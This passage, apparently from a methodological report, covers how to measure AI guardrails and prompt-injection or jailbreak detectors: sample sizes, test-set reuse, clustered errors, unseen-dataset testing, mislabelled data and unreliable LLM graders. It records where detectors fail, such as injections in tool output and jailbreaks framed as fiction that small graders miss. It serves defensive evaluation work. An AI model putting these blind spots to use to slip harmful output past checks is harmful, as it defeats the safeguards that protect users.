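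The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail whose false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur treats the two sets of results as independent, but a developer would normally give both models the same prompts. If the new model fixed some of the old model's errors and added none, about 1,600 shared prompts would be enough for a two-sided test, which is still three times the size of AdvBench. Kaur also points out that comparing two models is harder than the earlier task of putting a limit on one model's failures.

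Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the minimum detectable difference on real models before and after fine-tuning. With 35 questions from HarmBench, it ranged from 11 to 23 points in the share of harmful requests refused. In a check that any team could copy, Kaplan had each model answer every question twice and compared the two runs as if they came from different models. On a set of questions about self-interested behaviour, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

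### Choosing the winner on the test set

Most teams try many new versions, not just one, and keep the one with the best score. That version wins partly through luck, so its score on the examples used to select it is too high on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this by an older name, the winner's curse.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 guardrail configurations on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Each configuration used one of the 16 possible combinations of four optional safety instructions, with no filter, a "mild" filter or a "strict" one. The filter is a harmfulness classifier that replaces the model's answer with a refusal when the score is high enough. Abdulkadir first ran all 48 configurations on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. An automatic search program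 then ran 24 trials with only 10 prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 50 from each. The search found configurations about as good as the best of the original 48, in roughly an eighth of the time.

One improvement the paper reports is a fall in successful malware attacks from 48% to 38%, or from 24 to 19, when the strict filter is added to the bare model. A net gain of five cannot reach p < 0.05 in McNemar's test. Even in the most favourable case, where the filter stops five attacks that had succeeded and no attack that had failed now succeeds, p is 0.0625.

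There is another reason to doubt this result. Despite its name, the strict filter blocks less than the mild one, because its threshold is a score of 0.8 rather than 0.5. Given the same answers, it should not let fewer attacks through. Yet on the bare model the attack rate was 38% with the strict filter and 44% with the mild one. The model wrote new answers for each configuration, so luck could favour either filter. Results for both filters are available for 15 of the 16 combinations of instructions, and the strict filter did worse in ten, better in three and equally well in two. On average, 50% of malware attacks succeeded without a filter, 47.5% with the strict one and 43.5% with the mild one, which is the order expected from their thresholds, so the 38% looks like luck. Abdulkadir describes the study as a small proof of concept and warns that its samples lead to wide intervals and that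 the same classifier both filters and judges the answers.

With ten prompts, a single prompt moves a rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose all 48 configurations were truly 80% accurate and their results independent. Each would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of scoring 10 out of 10, and there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one did. For 24 trials, that chance would be 93%. Using the same test prompts for every configuration lowers these figures to the extent that the configurations succeed and fail on the same prompts. If all 48 agreed on every prompt, the chance would fall back to 11%.

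The inflation shrinks as the test set grows. For 48 independent configurations with a true accuracy of 80%, the best score would on average be:

| Test examples | Best of 48 scores | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20 points |
| 50 | 92% | 12 points |
| 500 | 84% | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 81% | 1 point |

Testing on new examples can show whether luck inflated the first result. Kaplan first tried questions covering seven kinds of misbehaviour and kept the two kinds on which harmful fine-tuning had caused the clearest change. On one of these, self-interested behaviour, the share of acceptable answers had dropped by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. Kaplan then wrote new questions, and the drop was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The first estimate was so rough that chance alone could explain the difference, but a smaller drop is also what one would expect after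 selecting the clearest changes.

The team in the running example may have the same problem after a single revision. If its engineers read the four missed attacks before they changed the detector, it is not surprising that the new version catches two of them. The change might not help it detect any other attacks.

### Why large benchmarks have held up better

If reusing a test set were always this harmful, the best-known machine learning benchmarks should have become worthless years ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both are collections of labelled pictures, and researchers had been tuning image classifiers on them for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could,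 and ran a wide range of existing models on the new images.

Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If the improvement had come from fitting the old test images, later models should have gained little on the new ones.

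Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily annotators had matched the pictures to their labels. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original on the hardest version and 2 points above it on the easiest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Test-set reuse could still account for some of that remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out inflation that affects all models' scores equally, though this would not mislead anyone who only wants to pick the best model.

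Competitions provide similar evidence. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, ranks entrants on one part of the hidden test data during the contest and on another part at the end. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study by Roelofs and others, which found that the first ranking predicted the second very well, even with thousands of teams in one contest. One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers were highly similar and that this similarity lets a test set stay reliable through more reuse. Shared mistakes also lower the 99.6% above.

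In the most direct experiment, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then chose one winner by its score on a separate validation set and another by its score on the test set. On the two image tasks, the winners had the same test score in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the scores varied from run to run, and the rankings hardly changed when every model had the same advantage. They therefore want researchers to report test-set tuning openly instead of treating it as a scandal.

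This is good evidence about benchmarks with thousands of examples, but it offers limited reassurance to a team with 40 attacks. On MRPC, a language task with about 4,000 examples in all, the two methods tied in only 13% of runs, and for four of the eight model types the inflation slightly exceeded the run-to-run variation. Selection also raises scores, whereas that variation can move them in either direction. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier work in which settings that did well in validation often did worse on new data, especially when a dataset had about 1,000 examples or fewer. The result about rankings also assumes that all the models had the same access to the test set, but a detector revised in response to its misses on that set has an advantage over any rival that wasn't.

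Reporting several measures at once, as most safety evaluations do, creates a further risk. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that changes only when a new entry clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much entrants can learn about the hidden examples. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements unintentionally follow a similar rule, which may be part of the reason old benchmarks lasted. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can weaken when there are many criteria, because far more entries can then be best on at least one of them. With a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test size may have to grow with the square root of the number of entries, which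 is much faster.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model tasks. Their entries sent each prompt at random to one of two models, and they used the scores to combine these entries by majority vote. In 95% of trials where the leaderboard revealed a score for each task, the attacker reached first place on the reused examples but not on fresh ones. When it revealed only a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack was deliberate and used thousands of entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

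The team should keep its 40 existing attacks for development and collect new ones for the final comparison between the two versions. It should settle on the new version and its threshold before anyone looks at the new attacks, and run the comparison only once, because repeating it after every batch of training data gives the new version more chances to win by luck. Splitting the existing examples, as Kaggle does, would leave 20 attacks in each half, of which a detector with 90% recall would miss about two. To have a good chance of confirming a rise in recall from 90% to 95%, the team needs about 280 new attacks.

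## Do more examples help if they resemble the ones already there?

The easiest way for the team to get 280 new attacks is to take ten it already has and ask a language model to rewrite each one 28 times. But each rewrite would add less information than an entirely new attack, because a detector that misses one version of an attack will probably miss many of the others. Under the sample-size formula, the rewrites would still count as 280 attacks.

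### What an extra example is worth

A source is whatever a group of similar examples has in common, such as a dataset, an author, a template or a family of attacks. Survey statisticians, who have the same trouble when neighbours give similar answers, correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples per source, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two examples from the same source. If ρ is 0, sharing a source makes no difference. If ρ is 1, the detector catches either all of a source's attacks or none of them, so testing more than one attack from that source adds no information.

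The formula comes from adding variances. If the result on one attack has variance σ², the total over m independent attacks has variance mσ². When the attacks share a source, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance becomes mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing the number of examples by the bracketed factor, the design effect, gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would measure recall equally well.

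A ρ of 0.1 sounds negligible. For a detector with 90% recall, it means that recall varies between sources with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is hardly surprising for attacks of different types. Yet it has a large effect on big corpora:

| Examples | Sources | Examples per source | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
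| 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 20.9 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |

Doubling a corpus of 1,000 examples by drawing more from the same ten sources adds only as much information as four independent examples would. Drawing the original 1,000 from twenty sources instead adds the equivalent of nearly 80, without increasing the number of labels needed.

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of sources divided by ρ, so ten sources with a ρ of 0.1 can never be worth more than 100 independent examples. Nine examples from each source are enough to reach half that limit.

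The team's 280 rewrites have a design effect of 3.7, so they are worth about 76 independent attacks. If ρ is 0.1, rewrites of 28 or fewer attacks can never be worth 280 independent ones, however many the team writes. At the same ρ, the team would need 840 attacks from 40 sources to match 280 independent ones, 504 from 56 sources, or 350 from 100.

When comparing two versions of a detector, ρ must describe the differences between their results, which can cluster even more tightly than the misses. Suppose the new version catches ten examples that the old one missed and makes no new errors. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. But if all ten examples are rewrites of one attack that the engineers had studied, the team has learned only that the new version handles that attack, which it could have learned from one or two examples.

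### How strong the correlation is in practice

When questions come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the results themselves:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. s is the score on a question, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows.

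On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On a third test, with three or four questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

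Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, asked whether a team can predict this loss before it runs an evaluation. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems in which a program fills each template with new names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and looked at how much the score varied from one set to the next. Only the number of templates changed:

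| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four cases, so a reader could not tell from the reported results that the last set was much less reliable. Because the correlation within a template was 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template doubles the work but lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

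On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project (ρ) was only about 0.035. Forty tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Much of this small effect came from differences in difficulty between projects. The effect of a shared source can therefore be very large or fairly small, so a team has to measure ρ on its own data.

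Earlier results can provide the estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as those of ten. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 source questions predicted that scores would vary 3.49 times as much with ten templates as with a hundred, and the measured figure was 3.52. The simple formula predicted 2.77 because it doesn't account for the fact that a hundred templates are a large share of those available, which makes those scores vary less. A team that kept its old detector's results, labelled by source, can make the same kind of estimate without running new tests.

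Such outside results are most useful when the new corpus has few sources, because clustered standard errors then rely on only those few to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole sources. Its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single software project, because there were no other sources to draw. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from the pilot, brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. These experiments concern mathematics and programming, and a ρ measured on one model may not suit another.

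In an example for safety benchmarks, Kaur assumes 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. She warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials gives only a rough guide. For published figures, she recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between sources.

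If the team's original 40 attacks came from four families of ten, they gave about as much information as 21 independent attacks, by the rough method. The interval around 90% recall then widens from 77–96% to about 70–97%.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

A test set can also share its sources with the training data. The classifier may then score well by recognizing the sources, and correcting the error bar will not reveal this.

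Fomin measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear probes, which score a message by computing a weighted sum of a language model's activations as it processes the end of the message. Fomin built probes on four language models and tested each in two ways.

The usual way is five-fold cross-validation. It mixes all the examples, splits them into five parts, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. No message is in both training and test, but almost every dataset is. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this, leaving 17.)

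The measure is AUC (also called AUROC), the share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless example that the probe ranks correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Language model under the probe | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

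The Llama probe put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation, but 8.8% when the dataset was left out of training. Cross-validation was also a poor guide to which probe to choose. The Llama probe narrowly came last of the four in cross-validation, but it was clearly better than both Qwen probes on unseen datasets.

Six datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could also compare accuracy dataset by dataset for the Llama probe:

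| Dataset | Official test messages | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |

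The probe scored 99.5% on Mosscap, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points, yet this is 20 points above its score when it had never seen the dataset. Deepset's 116 messages give an interval of 72% to 86%, which includes the left-out result. This is because Deepset is hard for the probe whether or not it has seen the dataset, not because the test is small. The tens of thousands of messages in the Mosscap test did nothing to prevent the 20-point gap.

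Enron contains only harmless emails, so any errors on it are false positives. The probe's false positive rate on Enron rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when it has not trained on Enron. The rate on Dolly, another harmless collection, is 0.4%. A team that measured false positives on Dolly would expect about four per thousand messages, but could get more than forty times as many if its users sent text like the Enron emails.

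Recall varies as much. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the Llama probe's left-out recall was 99%, 91%, 79%, 71%, 56% and 43%. The average is 73% and the standard deviation is 21 points, so differences between datasets account for about 23% of the variance. This gives a rough ρ of 0.23 for this kind of detector, which means six sources can be worth at most 26 independent examples. Treating the datasets' 23,120 prompts as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Treating the datasets as a sample of six gives a 95% interval for average recall of about 51% to 95%. This interval is crude, since nobody drew the six datasets at random and each result comes from a slightly different probe, but it is probably a fairer picture of what we can learn from the 23,120 prompts about the next dataset.

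### Why the probes depend on familiar datasets

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless messages. A probe that learns to recognize the layout of the Enron emails therefore classifies all those emails correctly without learning anything about attacks.

A message's source dataset is easy to identify from a model's activations. Fomin trained a classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a message came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope to match these features to recognizable concepts. A classifier that used the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time.

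Fomin then checked which features the malicious-prompt detector relied on. For each of the 50 features with the largest weights, he compared its weight in the full detector with its weight when he left out one dataset at a time. He called a feature a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset cut its weight by more than half. Of the 50 features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones give from 14% to 56% on Llama. Some shortcuts identified a dataset. Others responded much more often to attacks than to harmless messages, and looked like good signs of an attack until Fomin removed the dataset they depended on.

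Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed all 14 from the Llama detector, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The one-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap either. On five datasets that contain a real mixture of attacks and harmless messages, accuracy was still 12.5 points higher in cross-validation than when the tested dataset was left out of training.

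The obvious response is to improve the classifier, and Fomin tried seven standard repairs. The changes below are in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Repair | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a rival classifier cannot tell which dataset a message came from | +0.4 points, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
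| Give examples from large datasets less weight | −1.0 points |
| The same, but more gently | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples within each dataset | no change |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 points |

None of these attempts came close to closing the gap. The second, removing the directions that identify the dataset, raised recall by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions had practically no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks.

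Fomin tuned the seven repairs only moderately and applied them all to simple probes, so another method may still work. The choice of classifier did affect performance on left-out datasets, where a small neural network on the same Llama activations reached an AUC of only 0.841, against 0.912 for the simpler probe. Better classifiers do exist, but a team needs unfamiliar data to recognize them, because the cross-validated AUC of 0.996 left almost no room for any repair to show an improvement.

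### Is a left-out dataset still a fair test?

Leaving out a dataset can change the task as well as the examples. Mosscap is essentially the only source of password extraction in the collection, so a probe trained without it is tested on a kind of attack that was missing from its training data. Failing that test doesn't mean the same thing as failing on new examples of a familiar attack.

The AUC may also exaggerate the gap slightly. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and if one probe generally scores higher than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own messages well. The accuracy figures have a similar problem because they use a threshold of 0.5 everywhere, while the best threshold in Fomin's data ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of the loss therefore comes from poor calibration, but a team that encountered a new source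 after deployment would have no labels from it to help choose a better threshold.

New tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The probe caught only 43% of HarmBench even though its training data included AdvBench, and both datasets consist of direct harmful requests. The 48-point difference between these two datasets is larger than any difference between the average results for attack categories.

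Leaving out one dataset at a time is sometimes too lenient a test. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, so training on either one had been helping the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other text, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference compared with leaving out one dataset.

Counting sources by dataset name can therefore overstate their number. Qiu made a similar mistake at first. The GSM-Symbolic templates come in three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 original questions, but the first analysis separated pilot from test templates only within each level. In every split, at least 28 of the about 35 original questions in the pilot were also in the test. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged but made a secondary one worse. For a safety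 corpus, the equivalent is to keep all rewrites, translations and encodings of one attack on the same side of the split.

The left-out score may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a given team, depending on how much its future traffic differs from its corpus. Fomin also notes that the score doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the detector. It is still the better forecast for a team that expects new kinds of messages, since cross-validation estimates only how the detector would do on messages like those already in the corpus.

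### What 145 new prompts revealed

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation requires retraining, so someone who has only the finished classifier can't do it, but they can write new examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The public prompts were mostly known jailbreaks and ordinary conversation. Most of the new ones hid a questionable request behind a professional or personal pretext.

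Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly (Wilson interval 89% to 92%). On the new prompts it got 49 of 145 right, or 33.8% (about 27% to 42%). The new set was only a ninth the size of the public one, but it was large enough to show the difference, which was far larger than the uncertainty. Combining the two sets gives 85.3%, with a narrow interval of 83.4% to 87.1% that contains neither result. More public prompts would have narrowed that interval and moved it further from 33.8%.

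Comparing accuracy across the two sets can mislead, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will have lower accuracy on the new set even if its recall is the same. Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the published totals allow a close estimate. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

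| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The fall is real for the three best guardrails. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts, since the model caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets.

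This weakens Young's recommendation to judge guardrails mainly by the size of the gap. A small gap also doesn't show that a guardrail is accurate, since one that never flagged anything would have no gap in recall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap of the nine models listed, and Young suggests it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But it catches only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flags about a third of the harmless ones.

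A more serious weakness is that the new prompts all come from one author. Young acknowledges that this may favour styles of attack that the author expected to succeed. No calculation can correct for this, because prompts from one author don't show how much results would vary between authors. The prompts also fall into nine categories, with about 16 in each. If ρ is 0.1 within a category, they carry about as much information as 58 independent prompts, and the interval for Qwen3Guard widens to roughly 23% to 47%, still far below 91%.

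Some of the labels are debatable too. Several published examples labeled harmful resemble ordinary questions about safety or customer service, and a sensible guardrail might allow them. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their shared standard may differ from the one Alibaba trained its guardrail to apply.

So 33.8% is a poor estimate of how well Qwen3Guard would do on new attacks in general. But one counterexample is enough to show that its 91% does not carry over to every reasonable-looking set of prompts, and this test provides one. A buyer could not have learned this from the public results alone.

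### Memorized answers or an unfamiliar test?

Young suspects contamination, meaning that some of the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the guardrails' training data. Public test sets are especially vulnerable because anyone who gathers training data from public sources may collect them too. A contaminated score is weak evidence of how a guardrail handles new prompts, and adding more prompts from the same public sources only makes the estimate of that inflated score more precise.

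But the drop doesn't prove contamination, as Young accepts. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style and subtlety, so a guardrail that had never seen either set could also do worse on them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new prompts of the same kind as the old ones. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, and most of the drop there turned out not to come from reuse of the old test set. Young did rule out a badly worded instruction to the guardrail as the cause, since Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point across seven formats.

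A more dramatic case is in Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, which introduces a small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks and compares it with existing ones. The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the existing detectors, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 examples that a language model wrote for the project. On 200 examples from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, its F1 was 0.000. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorization, arguing that the language model may have reproduced attacks that were already public.

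A simpler explanation is that protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, while the harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of plain harmful requests. When Fomin tested ProtectAI's detector on such requests, it flagged none of them, though it flagged 74% of jailbreaks and every extraction attempt. Llama Guard 3 showed nearly the opposite pattern, flagging 97% of harmful requests, 29% of jailbreaks and 15% of extraction attempts. Their false positive rates were similar, at 4.2% and 3.0%. A corpus with only one category of attack could therefore make either classifier look useless.

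The zero also cannot be the best F1 over all thresholds, although Neves and colleagues describe it that way. Half of the 200 examples are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a fixed threshold. The detector's AUROC on the same examples was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

GuardNet's F1 also fell, from 0.92 on the 50 examples to 0.71 on JailbreakBench. The 0.92 depended on the threshold, since the default threshold gave 0.77. The 0.71 is only slightly above the 0.667 for flagging every prompt, and at the setting that produced it, GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

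The same project offers some evidence that variety matters in training as well. An early version had an F1 of 0.46 on outside data, and adding new datasets raised this to 0.87 with no change to the network's design. When the developers later removed sources with overly restrictive licences, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.02. These runs were exploratory, and the test sets changed between them. On JailbreakBench, two much larger language models beat GuardNet, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.81, which counts against the project's claim that variety matters more than size.

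### How far benchmarks are from real traffic

Even a corpus with many sources can differ from the queries a classifier receives in use. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One of her similarity measures counts shared words, giving rare words more weight, and the other compares sentence embeddings. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

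On two other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries. So agreement between them can't show that either one represents ordinary use.

Distance matters because a test puts a bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. A system could pass every benchmark prompt and still fail on most real ones if the benchmark almost never includes the kinds of prompts it fails on. Applying a test result to real traffic requires assuming that the test prompts resemble that traffic in the ways that affect failure, and Kaur's measurements make that assumption hard to defend for ordinary queries.

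These results don't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attacks. Most chatbot queries are harmless, so a collection of harmful requests should look different from them. AdvBench could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur says this too, and adds that no large public collection of real attack traffic exists to settle the question. She would rather researchers build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

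The difference between a guardrail's evaluation corpus and ordinary traffic mainly affects the measured false positive rate. A team with a running service can reduce that difference by taking its harmless examples from its own logs, where privacy rules allow. Its recall estimate will still depend on attacks that other people chose, at least until its own users have submitted enough attacks to test on.

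## What if the labels are wrong or cannot be had?

All the calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that a share e of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless. The classifier flags the truly harmful ones at its true recall and the mislabelled ones at its false positive rate, so

measured recall = recall × (1 − e) + false positive rate × e

If 5% of the examples labelled as attacks are actually harmless and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector that catches every attack has a measured recall of about 95%, and one with a true recall of 98% measures about 93%. More examples don't help if their labels are wrong just as often. With 40 supposed attacks, the second detector's measured recall has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the team would hardly notice a 5-point error. With 4,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from 92% to 94%, well below the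 true recall of 98%.

This kind of error takes fairly little work to fix when the detector is good. Out of 1,000 messages labeled as attacks, the detector with 98% recall appears to miss about 69, but about 50 of those are harmless messages that it correctly passed. Someone who reread only the 69 would find nearly all the wrong labels.

Labelling errors among the harmless examples do more damage. If 1% of the examples labelled harmless are really attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a true false positive rate of 1% appears to have a false positive rate of 1.9%. The team would then plan for almost twice as many false alarms as it will get. In the running example, the only false alarm could be a mislabelled attack.

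Wrong labels distort a comparison between two detectors less than they distort either detector's score. If 5% of the examples labelled as attacks are harmless, a 5-point difference in recall between two detectors with the same false positive rate shrinks to 4.75 points. But this calculation assumes that each detector flags the mislabelled examples as often as other harmless text. A detector trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned their mistakes, and its score will then be too high.

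### Graders that miss harmful answers

Few teams can pay people to label tens of thousands of answers, so many use a language model as the grader. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tests how much the choice of grader matters by having eight language models grade the same answers. Bin Safi wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in nine known styles of jailbreak, such as a fictional story or a question about the past, and gave the resulting 900 prompts to each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The graders sorted every answer into one of four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish.

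The reference labels came from a majority vote over three tries by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It labelled 152 of the Qwen answers compliant, and the last column shows how many of those each grader also labelled compliant.

| Grader | Qwen answers graded compliant | Gemma answers graded compliant | Agreement on the 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 14 |
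| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 143 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 149 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 151 |

On the Qwen answers, the highest rate is 24.8 times the lowest. On the Gemma answers it is 22.4 times the lowest, even excluding the grader that found no compliance. The three smallest graders mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Gemma-2-9B, for example, did this to 137 of the 152. The graders' instructions described evasion partly in terms of fiction, role-play and disclaimers, and several of the jailbreaks ask for harmful instructions in those forms. Of the 26 answers labelled compliant within a fictional frame in the reference, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B recognised none and gpt-oss-20b recognised all.

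Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78% of the Gemma answers but failed to find any of the compliant ones. The reference had labelled 71.6% of the answers refusals, so a grader that called every answer a refusal would have agreed almost as often. Counting the labels in each class is an easy way to detect this failure.

Such labels would also distort a test of a guardrail that screens answers. Suppose a guardrail flagged exactly the 152 Qwen answers that the reference labeled compliant. Scored against Llama-3.1-8B's labels, it would have 144 false alarms among 891 supposedly harmless answers. That false positive rate of 16% could lead a team to reject a good guardrail because of the grader's errors.

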